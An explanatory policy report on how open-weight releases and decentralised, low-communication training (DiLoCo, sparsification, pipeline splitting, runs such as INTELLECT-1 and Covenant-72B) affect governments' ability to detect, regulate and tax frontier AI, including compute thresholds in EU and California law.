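# Jobs, national security and state control when frontier AI is open or decentralised

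## What open and decentralised AI are, and where governments can intervene

Companies that build advanced AI usually keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Some publish a model, which anyone with enough hardware can then download, alter and run without asking permission. A few groups have also shown that computer owners in different countries can train a model together over the internet. Both practices change what a government can know about AI, what it can stop and what it can tax, so they come up in disputes over jobs, public revenue and national security.

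Openness and decentralisation are separate properties, though people often treat them as the same. Most open frontier models were each trained by a single company on computers it controlled. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a long calculation that predicts the next fragment of text, or token. The computer turns the input text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the model. Their computers work through trillions of tokens, compare each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

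A model's weights store what it learned in training, so anyone who has them can run the model and change it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of how governments treat open models, points out that fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on new data) can alter a model's behaviour and remove its safeguards at very little cost.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. The total is roughly six times the number of weights used on each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. For each token, each of these weights requires two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction.

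Marin 535B-A23B, a model that a US non-profit trained in the second half of 2026, makes a convenient example. It has 535 billion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some blocks of weights (about 23 billion here) go to work on any one token. The plan was to train it on 18.75 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is close to the 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations given in a Chinese press report, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Marin's 768 specialised chips did in less than three months what would take a computer doing a trillion operations a second more than 80,000 years.

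Inference means running a trained model to get answers or do work. It takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token, or about 46 billion per token for Marin's model. That is tiny compared with training, though the total becomes large across millions of users. Memory is the harder constraint, because the whole model has to be loaded even if only a fraction of its weights are used at any moment.

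Far more people can download Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, than can run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At four bits per weight, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI arithmetic, to run the model efficiently, though this is not a strict minimum.

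Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can log requests, refuse some of them, and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run a private copy without going through a provider. Full open source is a stricter condition that also requires the training code and enough information about the data for an outsider to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

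### Who controls the computers, and who may have the weights

Two questions sort the cases. Who controls the computers that train the model? And who may have the finished weights?

| | The provider keeps the weights | Anyone may download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer controls the training computers** | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), Marin 535B-A23B (Open Athena) |
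| **Many independent owners supply the training computers** | No prominent case | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and contributors) |

Claude Fable 5, a hosted US model from 2026, follows the ordinary commercial arrangement. Anthropic controls the training and keeps the resulting model. Kimi K3 differs only in what happened after training. Moonshot first offered it through its own apps and servers. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that the company then released the weights on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download, fine-tune and deploy. The release did not make the training any less centralised.

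Marin is the case most likely to mislead, because it is about as open as a project can be. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the project provides weights, intermediate checkpoints, the data recipe and the code. The team also published a forecast of the model's performance, based on runs 300 times smaller, and let the public watch the training live.

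The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing power. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes moving the whole operation onto Nvidia chips at one cloud company, CoreWeave. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) records that pretraining, the long main phase of training, ended on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. That was almost four weeks ahead of the announced date. Anyone could follow the run, but a government that wanted to halt it would have had to deal with one non-profit and one cloud company.

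Contributors on several continents supplied the computers that trained INTELLECT-1, and the machines exchanged updates at ordinary internet speeds. This was possible because of low-communication training, a family of methods that let machines work for long stretches between exchanges. The model has about 10 billion weights, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses INTELLECT-1 as its example of decentralised training. It distinguishes this from distributed training, in which one developer spreads a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Both use much the same techniques, but a distributed run still has one owner, so it belongs in the top row of the table.

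Their definition of decentralised training is stricter than the one used in the table, because it requires that no central body coordinate the work. By their own account, no project had fully managed that by 2025. INTELLECT-1 used computers from many owners, but a company, Prime Intellect, organised them. It seems more useful to count such runs as decentralised while recognising that someone still coordinates them.

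The empty cell has an explanation that is at least partly technical. In the usual method for training over the internet, each participating site trains its own full copy of the model and periodically reconciles it with the others. Contributors therefore already hold the weights, which are difficult to withhold because contributors need them to take part in the training.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models

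Capable open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies. In September, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, named four Chinese models as examples: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Moonshot has since published a successor to Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes as the same size as K3, with more training for coding and long tasks.

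American developers are releasing open models again. Amazon has an open-weight model, Ergo, and in November the US company Reflection introduced Beam, with 501 billion weights. Beam is another example of how a model can be open without being decentralised. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The report rates Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, a predecessor of the GLM model on Hedlin's list.

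All of these trail the best closed models, but how far depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days an open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's report cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. It also shows a general ranking from 1 September in which closed models hold the top four places and open models the next four. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

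In 2024 Epoch estimated the general lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (quoted in Özcan and colleagues). The methods differ too much to establish an exact trend, but the gap seems to have shortened.

Projects that publish everything are further behind the frontier. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Snowball, an earlier and smaller Marin model, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. So the models that outsiders can inspect most fully are, for now, some way behind those that matter most to a government worried about the frontier.

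### Five points where a state can act

A government can intervene at five points in the AI supply chain: the chips, the large data centres, the developer, the publication of the weights, and the use of the model.

| Point of intervention | After the weights are public | When many independent owners train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Remains | Remains |
| Large data centres | Remains for training, and for running the largest models | Removed for training |
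| Developer | Remains for future models, mostly gone for the published one | Weakened; removed if nobody coordinates |
| Publication of weights | Removed | Weakened, since contributors hold copies |
| Use | Provider's control removed; other hosts and users remain | Training method makes no difference |

Chips are the most durable of the five. A state can restrict who may buy or import advanced chips, and both open and decentralised AI still need them. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how computing power can be arranged but don't reduce how much a model needs, so they expect export controls to stay relevant. Anyone who downloads K3 also needs chips to run it. But only a state that controls the supply has this power. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced that its own Atlas and Ascend systems could run the model, and American rules about Nvidia's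 products do little to restrict the use of those systems.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues note that by 2025 the biggest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 households. A government can require the operators to report what they run, inspect them, or order a shutdown. Some laws attach duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold, and these laws work best where the computing happens in a few visible places. Governments keep these powers over training even if the developer later publishes the model. Distributed training makes the sites smaller and more numerous, but a known company is still responsible for them. With decentralised training, there may be no site big enough to notice and no single point where a government can shut the training down, so Kryś and colleagues regard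 detection and shutdown as the abilities most at risk.

The developer is the natural target for legislation. A state can demand safety tests, require a licence, or make the company liable for damage. It can regulate an open-weight developer like any other until the day of release, and it can still regulate that developer's next model. But the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded or force a correction onto them. In principle, decentralised training could leave no organisation to receive a court order. In the fully developed form that its advocates want, computers would join a training run without anyone's approval and check one another's work with cryptographic proofs. Present-day runs still have organisers whom a state can identify and locate.

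A government can forbid a model's publication, delay it or set conditions on it, but only before release. Afterwards the copies spread, and a ban can at most make them harder to find. Licence terms still apply, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that they hold anyone back, citing the alleged military use of Meta's models in China despite an explicit prohibition. In a decentralised training run, there may hardly be a moment of publication, since many parties hold copies from the start.

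Governments can also intervene when a model is used. With a hosted model, a state can work through the provider, which knows its customers and can cut them off or collect a tax. Open weights weaken the provider's exclusive position, but most people will still rent access from a company that has the hardware rather than assemble 64 accelerators of their own. When the K3 weights came out, Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases, counted seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Those companies are subject to the law of the countries they operate in, and K3's licence obliges large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

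Laws about how people use a model also still apply, whoever trained it, but authorities can enforce them only if they can find out about the use. That is easiest for big models in commercial data centres. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. In those cases, a government has no host to approach.

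## How a model can be trained over the internet, and how large it can get

Decentralised training weakens a government's control over AI only if people can use it to train models that matter. The main obstacle is slow communication between machines. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an early argument for decentralised training, gives typical speeds of about 500 gigabits per second inside a data centre and 200 megabits per second over the internet. Ordinary training depends heavily on the data-centre links, which are 2,500 times faster by these figures.

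### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model on many machines at once by dividing up the text. Each group of machines holds a full copy of the model and uses its own part of a batch of text to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The groups then average their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and go on to the next batch. A gradient has one number for every weight, so after each batch the groups exchange a set of numbers about as large as the model.

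Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), worked out how long this would take over home broadband. The example uses a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. At 63 million tokens per batch, training takes about 235,000 updates. For each one, a participant sends and receives a 32-bit number per weight at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed:

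2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

A company that trains across several of its own sites can buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The sites would have to finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, which would require 6 petabits per second, or 100 million times the speed of the home connection. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. NVIDIA has already trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site.

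People who pool scattered computers can't lay their own fibre, so they have to send less data.

### Exchanging updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the main method in 2023 and named it DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. It works in rounds, which Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out as follows:

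1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy separately, on its own share of the text, for a fixed number of batches. These are the local steps.
3. Each participant works out how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The participants exchange these changes and average them.
5. They apply the averaged change to the model they started from (the outer step) and begin the next round with the result.

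Suppose a weight starts a round at 0.50, and two participants move it to 0.46 and 0.48. The average change is −0.03, so a plain outer step sets the weight to 0.47 in both copies. In practice the outer step also has momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight moves further when successive rounds change it in the same direction.

With 500 local steps, participants exchange data once every 500 batches instead of after each one, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. But the copies drift apart between exchanges because each adapts to its own text, so the average of their changes is a less reliable update than a gradient that everyone calculates from the same weights.

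Charles and colleagues measured the effect with 30 local steps. They gave DiLoCo and ordinary training the same total amount of text and compared the final prediction error:

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million weights | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion weights | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies but shrinks as the model gets larger. With two copies, models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights had a lower error than with ordinary training.

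Making up even a 1% shortfall takes a lot of extra computation. From the same data, Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If each further eightfold increase has the same proportional effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the eight copies measured.

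Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, tested up to 128 participants, though with small models. DiLoCo's results got worse as they added participants. Their modified version, IsoLoCo, recovered much, but not all, of the lost quality by evening out the combined update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

It is less clear how long participants can go between exchanges. By Epoch AI's account, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. But in the tests in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), using 1,000 local steps instead of 100 made little difference to a model with 160 million weights and noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. For one variant of the method, going from 100 to 500 steps raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts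 text, from 19.4 to 23.2. So larger models seem to cope better with many participants but worse with long gaps. All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, for which both effects would matter.

### Making each update smaller

Participants can also shrink the update itself through quantisation, which means rounding each number so that it takes fewer bits to send. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per number instead of 32, and a later version of DiLoCo used 4.

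Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers that participants would otherwise send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues combined it with quantisation to train a 72-billion-weight model over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). They used SparseLoCo, a method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). For each block of 4,096 weights, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, for a total of 896 bits per block. Sending every change at 32 bits would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

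With error feedback, each participant stores the 98% of changes it did not send, reduces them by 5%, and adds them to its changes in the next round. If a weight repeatedly needs a small change in the same direction, the unsent changes add up until their total ranks among the 64 largest and is sent.

Streaming reduces waiting because participants send the update one portion at a time and keep training while the data is in transit. Combining streaming with infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers reduced bandwidth needs about 100-fold, according to Epoch AI.

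Google has tried a method derived from these between its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

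The system also keeps training when machines fail, which matters even more for a network of volunteers. In simulations with frequent failures, useful training continued at 88% of the ideal rate, compared with 27% for the ordinary method. Google owned all the machines in its run, so the training was distributed rather than decentralised.

### Recalculating the 5,000 years

With 500 local steps, the 235,000 exchanges in the DeepSeek example fall to 470. With 4-bit numbers, each takes an eighth of the time:

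2 × 671 billion × 4 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 25 hours per exchange

470 exchanges × 25 hours ≈ 490 days

These two changes reduce the transfer time from 5,000 years to about 16 months. With streaming, the transfers could happen during the calculations, but the run would still last at least as long as the transfers. A faster connection helps more. At 500 megabits per second in each direction, the transfers take about two months, which is short enough for a serious training run.

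How much these methods reduce a model's quality is uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, developers have yet to test many of them at scale or in combination. To compensate, eight participants might need 1.5 times the computation of a centralised run, and 10,000 might need six times. Those figures come from experiments with 30 local steps, so using 500 would probably require more computation, and rounding to 4 bits may add a little.

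The recalculation also leaves out memory. Every DiLoCo participant holds the whole model. At 16 bits each, 671 billion weights take up 1.3 terabytes, and training needs working memory on top of that, so no ordinary home computer could take part, however good its connection.

### Splitting one model across many machines

The alternative is to give each machine only part of the model. A language model consists of layers that process the text one after another. In pipeline parallelism, one machine holds the first few layers and passes its intermediate results, known as activations, to the machine with the next few. The machines then pass corrections back along the chain.

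This method suits large models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines have to send but increases the calculation about fourfold, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Compression also helps. The company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-weight model using Protocol Models, a technique that shrinks the activations by up to 100 times. In a later account of its training software, Pluralis describes a public run in which more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world trained a 7.5-billion-weight model.

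Cruz's *Orion-100B* extended the approach to a model with 100 billion weights. The developers divided the model into 16 parts and ran three copies on 48 single chips in five US data centres. Compression reduced each package of activations from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one place. The developers rented all the machines themselves, so this too was distributed training, though over the open internet.

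Splitting a model also changes who ends up with the weights. Someone who contributes a single chip may hold only a few layers, which are useless without the rest. An organiser could therefore use computers from many owners and still keep the finished model private, which DiLoCo makes difficult.

A more experimental approach avoids the chain of corrections by training each block of a model separately. Toth and Oprisa (2026) tested this on a small model in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. Every block learns to predict the same text, but from a version with a different amount of random noise added. The assembled model came close to a normally trained one, with an error of 1.36 against about 1.32. But in simulations of an unreliable network, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

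### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training machines adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which only requires running the model. The machines that do this don't need to exchange data with one another.

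The machines that generate attempts at tasks need up-to-date weights, which take time to download. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep working during the download, using a version of the model that is typically two to five updates old. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training.

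Prime Intellect is committed to decentralised training, but it found a single cluster more practical for the larger INTELLECT-3 and trained it centrally. Epoch AI takes the model's success as a sign that bigger decentralised runs of this kind could follow.

This division of labour favours decentralised networks, because developers are putting a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning. But INTELLECT-2 started from a finished model, and someone has to pretrain such a model first.

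### The runs so far

The computation estimates in the table use the rule from the previous section (six operations per weight per token), except for Protocol Models, where the range is Epoch AI's. The centrally trained Marin model is included for comparison.

| Run | Weights | Computation (FLOP) | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Protocol Models | 8 billion | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ | Model split across machines |
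| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Not comparable | Reinforcement learning on an existing model |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone with the hardware |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | One developer, rented machines |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | One developer, one cloud company |

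INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, used DiLoCo with 100 local steps between synchronisations. At its peak, 14 participants supplied 112 Nvidia H100 chips. The newsletter Import AI reported that the chips ran at 43% of their theoretical speed without communication and at 36% when contributors were spread around the world. That is a modest loss, but INTELLECT-1 was a small model.

Covenant-72B is the most significant run to date. Work began on 12 September 2025, according to templarresearch's *Checkpoint One*, and the team announced the finished model on 10 March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. Because participants might submit junk or copy one another, a program called a validator tested a sample of their updates to the model by measuring its error on a small amount of text before and after applying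 each one. The validator also penalised updates that helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, which suggested that the participant had not done the work.

At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 at a time. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. In the earlier INTELLECT-1 run, exchanging updates took 8.3 minutes for a model a seventh of the size.

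Participation was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour. Participants must also have had fast connections. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, and every participant downloads everyone else's. Doing that in 70 seconds with 17 participants takes nearly 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second for each node, which seems to fit only if it applied to each chip rather than to each participant. Either way, the network consisted of small professional installations rather than home computers.

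Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience, at the stage tested, 24.2%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and training recipe explain most of the gap. The result is good evidence that decentralised training can match centralised training of a similar size, but Llama 2 came out in 2023 and is almost three years older than Covenant-72B.

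Some projects advertise larger models, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how much training took place. Orion-100B processed only 1.1 billion tokens in about two days before its developers stopped training to save money. The run used roughly 1/700 of the computation used to train Covenant-72B. At the speed it reached, about 9,000 tokens per second, training on the usual 20 tokens per weight would have taken seven years. The company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, which it has demonstrated at 107 billion weights, but describes it as a training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a model that people can download.

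Bittensor next planned to train a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The plan followed a governance crisis on the network. An organiser who goes by Const replaced Covenant's system with a new one, Teutonic. TAO Daily reported Const's promise on Discord: "We are going to train 1 Trillion."

By August 2026, Teutonic had produced a model with 8.6 billion weights. Its model card, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, explains that participants competed instead of training together. Each took the current best version, trained it privately by any method, and submitted the result. If the new version predicted text better by a clear margin, it became the starting point for everyone else. The leading model changed 203 times in 2,163 contests over 70 days.

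Participants get round the bandwidth problem by exchanging only finished models. Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven benchmarks, with 75.3% on MMLU, although the organisers have not documented whether the training data included test questions. But every challenger has to be a model that one participant can train alone, because the method doesn't combine many participants' computers into one large training run.

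### Can the networks catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training at frontier scale was probably technically feasible, but that the networks were unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available methods. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit numbers and moderate sparsification would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1. Larger models also need proportionally more text, so training it would take 64 times the computation. Streaming could allow another fourfold increase, bringing a run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is still about 30 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025, so reaching the frontier would take further improvements such as heavier compression or faster connections. Covenant-72B has since shown that much heavier compression works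 at 72 billion weights.

The largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doubted that such rapid growth could last, and looked at two earlier networks to see how far it might go. Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

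The Bitcoin comparison is relevant for its financial incentives rather than its hardware. Long notes that mining doesn't use floating-point arithmetic, which AI training relies on, so miners couldn't simply switch their equipment over. Long, who is far more optimistic than Epoch AI, also concedes that volunteers alone won't be enough. At its peak, the volunteer network Folding@home had less than a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024. The Bitcoin and Folding@home comparisons both suggest that a large network would have to pay its contributors.

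From these two cases, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, runs would reach those limits sooner, in about 16 months for a factor of 50 and less than three years for a factor of 5,000. Growth at that rate would therefore end before the five and a half years needed to catch up.

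The 2026 runs suggest that growth has slowed. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the largest run grew about eightfold in 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if the 20-fold rate had continued from December 2025, someone would by now have trained a model with about 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest decentralised pretraining run, with one-twentieth as many operations.

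Its network was also slower than Epoch AI's forecast of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The published batch sizes and timings imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a trillion-weight model with every weight active would take more than 50 years to train on 20 tokens per weight.

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. A single company therefore already has a site as large as the upper limit Epoch AI took for a worldwide network.

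### Chips, money and data

The world has enough chips to train a large model over the internet. Epoch AI counted AI hardware equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of the total. A network that attracted 1% would have about 157,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as one of those data centres. But chip owners can usually rent out their chips or use them for their own work, so a network has to offer them something better.

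The published figures for Covenant-72B imply about 80 days of continuous training, with around 136 chips running at any time. At $50 an hour for each participant, the computing would cost about $1.6 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would take roughly 1,000 times as much computation. At the same efficiency, it would cost about $1.6 billion and need about 140,000 B200s for 80 days, before allowing for the quality lost by adding participants.

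Long argues that cost isn't decisive, because decentralised networks can use cheap power and idle machines and need much less cooling. More importantly, if a network can bring together more computing power than any company, it can train the best model, and users will pay for that. The difficulty is getting started, because contributors have to be paid before the model earns anything. Bittensor pays them in its own cryptocurrency, so its budget depends on what investors think the coins are worth. Leading AI companies can afford purpose-built data centres, which train models more efficiently, and Epoch AI expects them to keep using them.

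Data is probably a smaller obstacle. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on a public collection of web text, and Open Athena publishes the recipe for the 18 trillion tokens used to train Marin's model. A decentralised project could use the same material. It would have more trouble using licensed or confidential data, because contributors generally need copies of the text they train on.

Marin also shows how much easier it is to train a model centrally, even for people who want everything to be open. According to Dial, the team finished pretraining in November, having used about five times as much computation as the whole Covenant network had.

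A decentralised network may concern a government even if its models never match the frontier. Better chips and more efficient training methods steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so Epoch AI expects decentralised models not to trail very far behind. They could reach a dangerous capability some time after the leading companies do.

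## What dispersed training does to rules based on computing power

Compute thresholds work only if officials can find out how much computation a developer has used, and dispersed training makes that harder.

### Why governments chose computing power

A regulator could try to monitor any of the inputs to an AI model, including data, algorithms and people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is the most practical input to monitor because it has four properties.

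Large clusters of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds chips can also keep other people from using them. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government discovered in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. Few firms can make them, and a single manufacturer produces most of the world's advanced AI chips.

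Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a satellite image may reveal a data centre but can't show whether its computers are training a language model or simulating the weather. They also acknowledge that the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In 2024, they warned that decentralised training might make large runs harder to detect.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

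Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

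California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law bans training a model above its threshold.

Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised pretraining run so far, used about a twentieth of the computing power in the EU threshold and less than 1/200 of that in California's. At the average speed of its network, reaching the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four and a half years. So decentralised models currently escape these duties because they are small. Open-weight models from large companies could cross the EU threshold. One with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights would do so after about 16 trillion tokens, and Marin's team used 18 trillion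 to train a model with far fewer active weights.

The EU rule counts all the computation used for training, wherever it took place, so dispersing the computers does not change how the rule applies. But the authorities mostly rely on developers to report the total. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking it.

### What changes when training spreads out

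Kryś and colleagues name four risks: compute structuring, loss of detectability, the spread of capability, and having no single place to shut a model down.

Compute structuring means dividing a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. The term resembles "structuring" in banking, which means breaking up a deposit to stay under a reporting limit. Compute structuring mainly threatens rules that make cloud companies identify their largest customers, because those rules usually apply only above a certain amount of computation per customer. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, objected that any such limit shows people how to avoid the rule. Kryś and colleagues think detecting compute structuring would require cloud companies to share information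 with one another, and that work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

Detectability suffers even if nobody is trying to hide, since a decentralised run may have no site large enough to notice.

Decentralised training could also spread capability by letting more groups build advanced models. Kryś and colleagues expect this to matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so. Those companies currently spread far more capability than decentralised networks do. Kryś and colleagues accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind and defences improve.

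### Visible companies and open networks

Training runs are much less of a threat to detection when one large company spreads them over its own data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* calls this decentralised training, though it is distributed training in the sense used here. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even across all their sites. A government can follow those companies' chip purchases. The sites are still too big to keep secret, and connecting them takes major construction. Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, according to the analyst Dylan Patel.

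Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for pretraining. Transformer adds that the argument could weaken as companies do more reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute than pretraining.

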